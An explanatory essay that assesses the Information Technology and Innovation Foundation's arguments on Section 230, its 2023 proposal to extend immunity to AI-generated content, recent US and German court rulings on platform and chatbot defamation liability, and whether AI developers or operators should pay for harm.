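# ITIF on Section 230 and Liability for Generative AI

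## What does Section 230 protect, and why does ITIF defend it?

Section 230, a US federal provision in force since 1996, keeps courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. Social networks, marketplaces, review sites and hobby forums all rely on it, but senators from both parties want to repeal it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, defends it. In 2023, ITIF also asked Congress to extend the protection to some of what AI systems write, building on an older argument about websites and their users.

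### ITIF and its funders

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF as a nonprofit in 2006. ITIF holds that policy should nearly always favour more innovation, and its Center for Data Innovation applies that view to data-driven technology, including AI. The two ITIF authors who matter most here are Ash Johnson and Daniel Castro. Johnson, who earlier published as Ashley Johnson, is a senior policy manager working on Internet law. Castro formerly directed the Center for Data Innovation and became president of ITIF on May 4, 2026 (ITIF, 2026).

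ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists the donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, but not how much each gave. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as the Motion Picture Association and Universal Music, whose interests often clash with those of the platforms. ITIF says it is editorially independent, and its arguments may be right whoever pays for them. But Meta is the defendant in both of the 2026 rulings discussed below, so ITIF's factual claims are worth checking against outside sources.

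### How the shield works

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. An interactive computer service is practically any website or app that many people can reach. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a service that helps create content is also a content provider, and Section 230 does not protect it from liability for that content.

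Suppose a user of a neighbourhood forum falsely writes that a named plumber steals from customers' homes, and the plumber loses work. He can sue the user for defamation. If a newspaper had printed the same accusation in a reader's letter, he could probably sue the newspaper too. But Section 230 bars him from suing the forum over the post, because the claim would treat the forum as the publisher of someone else's words. A judge can dismiss the claim at the start, even if the plumber had complained and the forum left the post up. If the moderators delete the post, a second clause protects them from a suit by its author, as long as they acted in good faith. But if the forum's staff put their own headline, "Thief exposed", over the post, the forum has created that headline and can be held liable for it.

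Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain sex-trafficking claims. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but it overrides those that are inconsistent, which lawyers call preemption.

Section 230 only takes claims away. A plaintiff who gets past it still needs a ground for liability, and three recur in arguments about technology:

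- Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care.
- Strict liability attaches to harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care.
- Product liability is the law under which makers and sellers answer for harm from defective products, through claims over design, manufacture or warnings. Depending on the claim and the state, it may work like either of the other two.

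### Why ITIF wants the shield, and what it would change

ITIF's defence of Section 230 begins with two earlier court cases. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a service that exercised no control over what users posted escaped liability, but in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a service that moderated posts lost. ITIF's *Proposals to Reform Section 230* (Johnson and Castro, 2021) describes the result as a penalty on good-faith moderation, which Congress passed Section 230 to remove.

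The rest of the defence is about cost. Services that carry other people's words attract legal claims over them. Many of these claims are weak, but even a weak one is expensive to fight through evidence-gathering and trial. Section 230 lets the service end such a claim early. Without it, Johnson and Castro argue, a large company would hire more lawyers and moderators, while a small forum, or a big site with little money such as Wikipedia, would have to risk suits it cannot afford, change what it offers or close. Services that stayed open would delete anything doubtful, including lawful speech, because they would be liable for what their users said. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship. Users might also have to pay for services that are now free. Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, points out that many services are free because of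 advertising, which makes rules that cut into advertising a threat to them.

It is hard to know how much of this would happen. Johnson and Castro don't estimate the cost of a typical suit. Their best evidence is what followed the 2018 sex-trafficking exception to Section 230. Craigslist closed its personals section, other services dropped dating or classified pages that traffickers might have misused, and some messaging and storage companies removed legal adult material. This looks like collateral censorship, but Brookings' *Back to the Future for Section 230 Reform* notes that the 2018 law also created a new offence of promoting or facilitating prostitution. Some of those companies may have feared the new offence more than the loss of Section 230's protection.

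ITIF defends Section 230 but supports amending it. In 2021, Johnson and Castro conceded that some sites exist to host illegal material and hide behind the law. They warned that defenders who refused any change would leave the drafting to the law's opponents, and they asked Congress for a package of amendments.

Its first part would insert the words "acting in good faith" into the key sentence, so that only providers and users who met that test kept the protection. Johnson and Castro left courts to define the phrase. A site would fail the test if a reasonable person would think it was built for illegal content. A service that deliberately ignores its own rules against such content might also fail. They call the amendment narrow, yet they also say that services which negligently let illegal or harmful content spread should not qualify. That is a large concession, because almost any plaintiff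 can allege negligence, and a judge can seldom settle the allegation before seeing evidence.

Johnson and Castro acknowledged that a good-faith test would make nuisance suits harder to dismiss, which is the problem they want Section 230 to prevent. The second part of the package, a voluntary safe harbour, is meant to fix this. Industry, civil society and government would agree on standard measures against illegal activity, which would differ between, say, social networks and cloud hosts. The Department of Commerce would certify that the process had been fair but would have no power over the content of the measures. A service that passed an outside audit would then face limited financial liability, though a court could still order it to take material down. The safe harbour would not require a service to monitor everything or to remove posts on notice. It might well discourage people from suing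 for money, but a limit on damages does not by itself get a case dismissed early, so the safe harbour solves only part of the problem.

The last part would expand federal criminal law, which is already exempt from Section 230. Johnson and Castro's main example was posting sexual images without the subject's consent, which was then a crime in most states but not under federal law. Congress addressed this in the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025.

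Others would go further towards a duty of care. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* would make Section 230's protection depend on services taking reasonable steps against unlawful content. It would also change court procedure so that services did not bear heavy costs from meritless claims.

### The case for repeal

On December 17, 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Four more senators from each party joined them. Graham said that people harmed by the platforms should have "their day in court" (Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, 2025). Durbin added that the deadline would bring the companies to negotiate, and that if it did not, victims would still be able to sue.

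The argument for repeal is better than its slogans about Big Tech suggest. In the plumber example, if the author of the post is anonymous or has no money, the plumber bears the whole loss, even though the forum sold advertising beside the accusation and was the only party able to take it down. A newspaper or a shop would not have the forum's legal protection. Repeal would not by itself make the forum liable, because the plumber would still have to prove every element of his claim and the forum would keep its ordinary defences. Brookings says that most proposals to narrow the section would likewise remove an automatic bar and leave the outcome to the court.

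Two days after the bill appeared, ITIF responded with a statement, *Sunsetting Section 230 Would Harm Platforms, Users, and the Digital Economy* (2025). The reasoning is in the 2021 report, where Johnson and Castro wrote that repeal would return the country to *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont*. That is too confident, because both were decisions of New York trial courts, which bind no other court, and nobody knows what rule judges would adopt after thirty years without having to choose one. To critics who would overturn those cases as well, Johnson and Castro reply that large platforms would adapt, small ones would struggle, and all of them would delete more. In *Fact Checking the Critiques of Section 230*, Johnson and Castro (2021) reject the idea that the law is a gift to Big Tech, since small organisations and individuals rely on it too. Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship,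 Children's Safety* reports the opposite argument from a 2026 Senate hearing, that Section 230 lets large platforms host and promote inflammatory content at a scale no small rival can match.

The point about deletion is the stronger half of ITIF's answer. Johnson and Castro use the example of the #MeToo movement, arguing that a host would have little reason to carry users' accusations if the people accused could sue it. The forum hosting the post about the plumber is in the same position. It can't find out whether he steals, and it loses almost nothing by deleting the post, so under a threat of liability it would delete true warnings along with false ones.

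In June 2026, Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* listed only two actions on the bill, its introduction and its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, both on the first day. Senators seemed to oppose full repeal at a hearing earlier in the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal*. MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026) reported that Durbin again called for an end to Section 230 in March, after juries in New Mexico and California had found social media companies liable with the law still in force.

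### The German ruling on scam advertisements

Courts have moved faster than Congress. On September 16, 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court held Meta liable for fraudulent ads that third parties had placed on Facebook and Instagram. The ads used the name and logo of Finanzfluss, a German financial-education company, and the face of its co-founder to draw people into WhatsApp groups that promoted fake investments. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) reports that the claimants flagged more than 250 infringements in one month and had to assign an employee to this full time. Meta removed what they reported, sometimes only after weeks, and near-copies appeared almost daily. The court ordered Meta to stop the ads, pay compensation and disclose what it had earned from them, according to Anadolu Agency's *Alman mahkemesi, Meta'yı platformlarındaki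 "dolandırıcılık amaçlı reklamlar"dan sorumlu tuttu*.

European law gives hosts less protection than Section 230 does. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is exempt from liability for illegal content only if it doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. Meta claimed that exemption as a neutral host. The Frankfurt judges relied on *Coyote System*, a June 2026 ruling by the EU's highest court. The court held that a platform has control over users' content, and loses the exemption, if its algorithm decides how and in what order that content appears.

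Johnson objects that ranking is automatic. She argues that a company that sorts billions of items by software has not read them, so inferring knowledge from sorting would require it to know everything it carries. She adds that holding platforms liable does nothing about the fraudsters themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has made much the same complaint about *Coyote System*, saying that it confuses arranging content with controlling it.

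This criticism of the legal reasoning is persuasive, but it is less persuasive about the case itself. Johnson's post defends a rule based on knowledge, yet it leaves out the hundreds of reports that had alerted Meta to the advertisements it was slow to remove. A narrower judgment could have rested on those delays, though new copies that nobody had yet reported would have remained a hard question. Her point about fraudsters also omits Meta's own choices. Baneke and colleagues cite internal documents obtained by Reuters showing that Meta removed a suspected scam advertisement only when its system rated the likelihood of fraud at 95% or higher. Liability would give the company a reason to lower that threshold.

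In the United States, Meta would have kept its Section 230 protection despite the reports, because the law has no notice rule. Johnson and Castro opposed adding one in 2021. A federal trademark claim over the logo could still have gone ahead under the exception for intellectual property. In May 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations.

### The Ninth Circuit and early dismissal

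The American ruling most relevant to ITIF's argument about cost came on August 10, 2026, from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) arose from thousands of suits by individuals, school districts and states, which allege among other things that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in adolescents. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred some claims and let others proceed. Meta and TikTok appealed without waiting for a trial.

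Federal courts normally allow one appeal, after final judgment. A narrow exception allows an earlier appeal of an order that conclusively settles an important question separate from the merits, if a later appeal would come too late to help. Meta's case depended on that last condition. An official with immunity from suit meets it because a trial would destroy the official's right not to stand trial, but a defendant with only a defence against liability can still have the verdict reversed on appeal.

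Meta argued that the phrase "No cause of action may be brought", in the section's clause on state law, means there can be no trial. The judges read the phrase as part of a preemption rule, perhaps meant to cover suits that seek a court order instead of damages. They reasoned that Congress is explicit when it wants to spare someone a trial, and cited an antitrust statute that expressly gives certain defendants a right to avoid the burden of discovery and trial. They held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and dismissed the appeals. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided the question directly, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

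Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, their coverage on the technology blog Techdirt, say this ruling removes the part of the law that mattered. They argue that the whole benefit is getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible, and that a service that must go through a trial before it can appeal has already lost it. They also cite the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who says the court misread the drafting record and that Congress added the disputed phrase to prevent litigation. However, early appeals spare defendants expense partly by delaying plaintiffs. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, explains that courts prefer a single appeal because parties who could appeal every ruling could make a case endlessly longer and more expensive.

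The Ninth Circuit's ruling does real but limited damage to ITIF's argument. A service can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a claim at the start, and the plumber's suit against the forum would end there as before. The judge in the Meta case cut back the claims on Section 230 grounds. But if the judge refuses to dismiss, a service in the western states can't appeal immediately as of right. It can ask the judge's permission to appeal early, which Meta sought once in this litigation and did not get. Otherwise it must pay for evidence-gathering and perhaps a trial, or settle. This is hardest on a small company that has a good defence but a judge who got the law wrong, the kind of defendant ITIF worries about. ITIF's own good-faith test would limit early dismissal more than the Ninth Circuit did, because it would make the first motion harder to win in every case.

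## Should Section 230 cover text that an AI system writes?

In *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), published less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, ITIF argues that Section 230 probably does not protect a company from liability for text its AI system writes. It recommends that Congress amend the law to provide that protection. ITIF's reading of the current law has held up well. The recommendation is harder to defend, because the wording ITIF proposed would protect far more than its reasons can justify.

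### What the law covers now

Section 230 covers only content that someone else provided, so a search engine is not liable for the links and short extracts it takes from other people's websites. Generative AI produces new content, and ITIF found it hard to imagine a search engine persuading a court that Section 230 covered that content. In remarks on ITIF's website in May 2023, Johnson likewise said that a company would struggle to argue that it did not help create content its own system had generated.

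The law's two authors agree. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, as saying in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said in February 2026 that the law does not apply to generative AI, according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in 2023 during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the Supreme Court left open whether Section 230 covers recommendations. These remarks do not bind courts, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also seemed to distance AI companies from Section 230 when a senator asked him about it in May 2023, as Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* notes.

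No US appeals court appears to have decided the question, and AI companies have given judges few chances to. OpenAI chose not to invoke Section 230 in the first AI defamation suit to reach a decision, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. In the Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) rejected a motion in which Google did not raise Section 230. Plaintiffs in other chatbot cases, including those over deaths, have mostly challenged the product's design, and Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that courts have handled these claims without discussing Section 230.

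The closest thing to an answer comes from *Bouck v. Meta*, in which people who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued over the Facebook ads that drew them in. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images to add to an advertiser's message. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he held that Section 230 did bar a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own ads. The law professor Goldman (2026) writes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers what a model copies word for word but not what it composes.

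*Bouck* is a weak precedent. The judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that his decision binds no other court. He dismissed the case in June. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made false statements, but that argument turned their complaint into a securities claim, which federal law did not let them bring under state law. Still, the March ruling follows naturally from the words "in part" in the statute.

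Websites can also use AI for tasks other than writing. In 2024, the same California court held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*.

### The amendment ITIF proposed

ITIF's argument about cost also applies to AI. Without Section 230, a company could not count on early dismissal of a lawsuit, even if it would eventually win on free-speech or other grounds, and it might respond by raising prices or dropping AI features. ITIF therefore asked Congress to protect services and users from liability for content automatically generated using "information provided by another information content provider". It compared generative AI to a search engine, since both take a user's request and build a result from information found elsewhere.

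ITIF admitted that Congress was unlikely to broaden Section 230 any time soon. It does not appear to have restated or withdrawn the proposal since then, and its December 2025 statement was about the bill to repeal the existing law.

The comparison with search fits poorly with ITIF's account of current law, in which a search engine is not liable because it did not help write the results. An AI system may start from the same query and web pages, but people sue over the text it produces. How much this difference matters depends on the answer the system gives, as the example of the plumber from the neighbourhood forum can show.

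Suppose someone looks up the plumber and reads in an AI answer that a forum user has accused him of stealing. ITIF is right that the company should not be liable for this accurate summary of a defamatory claim. A search engine could show an extract of the same post without liability. The plumber can still sue the person who wrote the post, and the company is no better placed than the forum to find out whether the accusation is true. But the answer does have to attribute the accusation to the forum user, because if it simply calls the plumber a thief, the company is making the accusation itself.

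Now suppose the forum post only mentions the plumber's prices, while a newspaper reports that another plumber with the same surname has gone to prison for theft. An AI answer merges the two men. Everything in it came from someone else, so ITIF's wording would seem to protect the company. But neither the newspaper nor the forum user wrote anything false about the plumber, so he would have nobody to sue. Brown recounts that the law professor Eugene Volokh made this objection in 2023, arguing that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

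### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

Something very like this happened to two German publishing companies. In January 2026, a search for one publisher's name and the German word for a scam brought up an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results. It opened with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and tied it to companies that trap people in subscriptions. It also offered advice to victims. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the publishers' lawyer complained on February 2, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form, and that a search on February 10 still produced similar text.

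On May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued a preliminary injunction against Google, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court barred, among other statements, claims that one of the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money they had already paid and ignored their letters.

Google relied on German precedents that make a search engine liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The judges held that those precedents did not apply, because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview used its own words and structure, and it connected the publishers to certain companies when none of the linked pages did, so if Google were not liable for that connection, nobody would be. The precedents also relied on the idea that the internet would be unusable without search engines. The judges accepted that this was true of links, but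 they considered summaries a convenience.

Google defended its AI Overviews with arguments similar to ITIF's. It told The Decoder, for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that the feature is designed to reflect information already on the web and that people can check it for themselves. The judges had already rejected the second argument, saying that a self-contained answer gives readers little reason to check it and that a summary everyone had to verify would not be much use.

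The judges' most damaging finding for ITIF is that Google could have compared its summary with the pages it cited without contacting anyone. A good part of the argument for Section 230 is that a host cannot investigate what strangers say about each other. Google only had to make that comparison, not investigate the publishers' business practices.

Checking every answer before anyone sees it would be much harder. The Decoder cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 were correct 91% of the time, but that the linked sources did not back up 56% of the correct answers. A strict checking rule might block many true answers along with the false ones. The Munich judges did not have to decide whether Google must check in advance, since the publishers had notified it. A duty that began only when a company was notified would be easier to meet. Collateral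 censorship would also be less of a worry, since taking down an AI summary silences no user and leaves the underlying pages online.

The ruling may still be reversed. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. German law also favored the publishers more than American law would have, because it required Google to prove that the damaging factual claims were true. Even so, two of the publishers' complaints failed, one because neither overview contained the statement they objected to.

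Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that other German courts are moving in the same direction. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could make Google liable, although it found that the overview in that case was not false. Germany's highest civil court may settle the matter, because a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal in a related case.

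### When the claim has no source

An AI system can also invent an accusation that is not in its sources. ITIF seems to think its amendment would not cover this, since it has a separate argument for false content "not based on third-party information", but the proposed wording is less clear. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and every answer starts with somebody's prompt, so a company could claim that everything its system produces is generated "using" information from others. In *Bouck*, the scammers' instructions to Meta's tool would count as such information, so the amendment could protect Meta from liability for false investment promises that its own software wrote.

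In the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, a lawyer for one of the plaintiffs discussed below proposes that a company should not be able to say its chatbot merely remixed existing text if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist until the chatbot produced it. The rule is sensible, but to apply it a court would often need evidence of what the system had drawn on, and ITIF wants to spare companies the expense of getting that evidence. If courts read the amendment broadly, they would end cases early and leave people like the Munich publishers with no remedy. A narrow reading would preserve the remedy, but companies would have to litigate over where each false sentence came from.

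### Would most of these suits fail anyway?

ITIF argued that most suits over claims an AI system invents would fail. It wrote that AI systems make things up without malice, which public figures have to prove to win a defamation case. It added that unprompted falsehoods about private figures were likely to be rare.

Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The Supreme Court wanted to leave room for mistakes in public debate. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it declined to extend the rule to private people because they have not sought attention and are less able to answer a falsehood in public. States may let them recover for negligence, and many do. The plumber would usually have to show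 only that the company failed to take reasonable care, so ITIF's point about malice does not apply to his case.

Even when a public figure sues for defamation, software's lack of a state of mind matters little. Courts ask what the responsible people at the company knew, and those people can find out that their system is repeating a falsehood.

The first American suit to reach a decision favored ITIF's position. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of him embezzling money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings would stop a reasonable person from taking the output as fact, and that OpenAI had been neither negligent nor malicious, given its work to reduce false output. The negligence finding matters most here because it suggests that a private plaintiff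 could lose in the same way.

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with his suit against Google over 22 outputs, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a made-up criminal record. He had complained about Google's chatbot as early as December 2023, and Google's legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, before the first of the 22 outputs. In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. The letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them. If those people did nothing, that would be evidence of actual malice.

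At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Adams let Starbuck rely, for now, on output in which Google's AI "admitted" that it was built to damage him and had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 people. A chatbot's account of its own design and audience is poor evidence, and Starbuck will need better evidence later. The ruling weakens ITIF's prediction that the malice requirement would defeat such suits, at least when the company has been warned. But it supports ITIF's prediction about cost, because Google must now go through evidence-gathering in a case it may well win.

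Other suits have resolved little. Starbuck also sued Meta in April 2025, and they settled four months later. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) mentions another case that went to arbitration. According to The Daily Record (2025), no plaintiff had won by November 2025. In June 2026, Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) described the early suits as struggling.

Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google is the best test of ITIF's claim about private figures. Customers of the Minnesota solar company, which has 200 employees, cancelled after Google search results falsely stated that the state attorney general had taken action against it over deceptive sales practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the company tried Google's correction tools without success before it sued. It is seeking more than $100 million, and in January 2026 a federal court sent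 the case back to the Minnesota courts, according to Quinn Emanuel. If they treat Wolf River as a private figure, it will probably not have to prove malice to establish liability. It can also point to lost contracts, which The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?* gives as one reason lawyers find the case interesting.

Wolf River and the Munich publishers show that this can happen to ordinary businesses, but not how often. Oumi's 91% figure does not help much, since most wrong answers defame nobody. ITIF may be right that such falsehoods are a tiny share of all answers, but at Google's scale a tiny share could still harm many people. A business that loses a customer this way may never learn why. Rarity is also an odd reason for immunity, because if AI systems seldom defame private people, companies will face few of these suits and need less protection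 from them.

### What Congress has considered

The main proposal in Congress took the opposite position from ITIF's. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 1993, the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), which would waive immunity for "claims and charges related to generative artificial intelligence". That December, Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can stop, and it was blocked (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023).

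The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned that the bill could stop the next digital revolution before it started. R Street, a free-market think tank, wants Section 230 to protect AI companies, as ITIF does, but it writes as if the law already protects them. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, also treated the immunity as existing, asking why the senators would otherwise bother to remove it. They were probably trying to settle a doubt about the law, as Congress often does, and Hawley's office described the bill as a clarification.

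Reason's 2023 article relied on the legal scholar Jess Miers, who has since told the magazine that chatbot companies at least partly create what their systems write and so fall outside Section 230. Brown, writing in Reason in 2026, largely accepts this. She opposes a blanket exclusion and would let courts decide the cases, but she does not go as far as ITIF's amendment.

The objection that S. 1993 is too broad is a good one. Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill* called it so poorly drafted that it would cause problems across the internet. According to the sponsors' summary in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, the bill covers claims involving the "use or provision" of generative AI. If the plumber's accuser had used a chatbot to polish his post, the forum might lose its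 protection for words it had no part in writing.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, drew a better line before the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) argued that a company chooses a model's training data, tunes it and sets the terms on which it runs, so the output is not the information of "another". A site that only hosts AI-written posts from its users could keep its protection. Carson thinks this is already the law, but he wants Congress to make it explicit because courts have read Section 230 too broadly before. He also warned against giving a young industry an immunity that would be hard to take back once it had grown powerful. That is a fair criticism of ITIF's amendment, which would have set the rule before any court had heard a case like Wolf River's.

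ITIF has a stronger point about people who try to make an AI system defame someone. Miers agrees that it is hard to justify liability when a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity. Congress could write one that covered those cases and accurate, attributed summaries, without protecting a company whose system had treated two plumbers as one person.

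## Should the developer or the operator of an AI system pay for the harm it does?

ITIF says the operator should pay, mainly when it was careless or meant harm. Castro took this position in his November 2023 *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"*. The operator is whoever puts an AI system to use, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with it, and the developer is whoever made the underlying model. Castro's rule works well when a business has used a sound model poorly, but it works badly when the model itself is defective. ITIF's proposal on Section 230 would also exempt some of the operators that the rule makes responsible.

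### Castro's case for operators

Castro began his remarks on liability by saying that it exists to compensate people who have been harmed and to make businesses pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to sell safer products.

Castro chose operators because they make the most important decisions about how an application affects people and can better foresee the harm it might do. The same language model might run a shop's customer-service chatbot and a healthcare application. He argued that the model's developer is badly placed to predict what could go wrong in each, while the business that built the application knows who will use it and for what.

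How much an operator should pay depends on a principle called algorithmic accountability, which New and Castro (2018) set out in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation. An operator should have controls to verify that a system works as intended and to find and correct harmful outcomes. If something went wrong, a regulator would ask whether the operator could show that it was neither negligent nor trying to cause harm, and that it acted responsibly to limit the damage. Penalties would range from little or nothing for harmless accidents to the most severe for deliberate harm. New and Castro argue that new technology always makes mistakes, and that punishing them all alike would reduce innovation.

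They also expected the market to discourage most flawed algorithms, because a flawed algorithm usually hurts the organisation using it. A bank that misjudges borrowers, for example, loses money. But they admitted that this fails when the harm falls on somebody else, as when a biased parole system harms prisoners but has little effect on the court using it.

The 2018 report was about how severely regulators should punish a company. In 2023 Castro applied the same principle to liability, where there is also an injured person to compensate. The principle suits compensation less well, since a patient is just as ill whether the clinic that harmed them was careful or careless. Negligence law has always left some victims unpaid in this way, so Castro's position is conventional, but it only partly serves the first of the two purposes he named. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*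 praised the 2018 report's flowchart for setting penalties after an injury, but suggested that regulators and industry also work out good practices to follow beforehand.

### A wrong dose from a clinic's chatbot

Suppose a clinic licenses a general model from a developer, adds its own instructions and a table of drug doses, and puts the resulting chatbot on its website. A mother asks how much of a medicine to give her child, the chatbot's answer is ten times too high, and the child ends up in hospital. Whether the developer or the clinic pays depends on the legal rule and on what caused the error.

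| What went wrong | ITIF's rule | Product liability | Strict liability for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic loaded a faulty dose table, which the model repeated correctly | The clinic | The clinic, for its own negligence | Probably the clinic, for its own negligence |
| The developer knew that the model sometimes misplaced decimal points and told nobody; the clinic had tested the chatbot sensibly | Probably nobody | The developer | The developer |
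| The model made a rare error that no known test would have caught | Nobody | Probably nobody | The developer |

Where the table has "nobody", the family bears the loss. The first row is the kind of case Castro had in mind, and all three rules give the same sensible answer. The second row is the difficult one for ITIF. Castro asked Congress to "focus" liability on operators, which is not quite the same as making developers immune, but he didn't say when a developer should pay. Here the developer had the knowledge that was supposed to justify making the clinic liable. It might even have learned of the fault from hundreds of other clinics, when this clinic had never seen it.

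Product liability would apply to the developer only if a court treated the model as a product. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures that would settle whether it is one. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat the developer of a highly capable model as its manufacturer. The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and so caused the harm, but routine fine-tuning and added instructions would not count as substantial alterations. The clinic would therefore not become the manufacturer by setting up its chatbot, though it could still be liable for its own part in the harm.

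Under existing law, both the developer and the operator can sometimes be liable. In a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, a federal court in California held in 2024 that both Workday and an employer using its software could be directly liable, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*.

### The conflict with ITIF's Section 230 proposal

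Castro told the senators that operators should be responsible, then asked them to shield online services from liability for AI-generated content based on other people's information. These recommendations conflict for a search engine that answers questions with AI. As an operator, it would have to pay for harm caused by its negligence under the first, but the second would often exempt it.

The clinic might avoid liability too. If its chatbot had misread the dose on a drug company's website, the clinic could argue that the answer was generated using information from someone else. A court might decide that the clinic's duty to its patients was a separate matter, but ITIF's wording makes no such exception. If the clinic won that argument, Section 230 would protect it, and the developer would not be liable because it was not the operator. The family would have nobody to sue, and neither company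 would have the incentive to improve that Castro says liability provides.

Castro justifies the exemption by arguing that a service using AI should not face liability when "nearly identical services" do not. The principle is good, but the result depends entirely on which services are compared. Castro uses ITIF's comparison between an AI answer and a search result. One could as easily compare the answer with an article by a journalist who had read the same sources, and a journalist who negligently gets them wrong can be sued. For the clinic, the nearest equivalent is a nurse on a telephone advice line, and few people would think she should be immune if she misread a leaflet and advised ten times the right dose for a child.

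Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the same principle without creating an immunity. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), he argues that courts should use existing law on negligence, fraud and discrimination whether a person or a machine caused the harm. A defendant would face no extra risk for using AI and could not blame the AI. His approach fits Castro's rule for operators much better than the Section 230 proposal does. To reconcile his two positions, Castro would have to limit the exemption to accurate, attributed summaries.

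### Why developers might have to pay

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, gave the same Senate forum nearly the opposite advice. Arnold argued in *AI Insight Forum* (2023) that injured people will tend to sue the business closest to them, which is often small and least able to prevent the harm. The developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, monitor it afterwards, and fix or withdraw it, while the clinic can do little of this.

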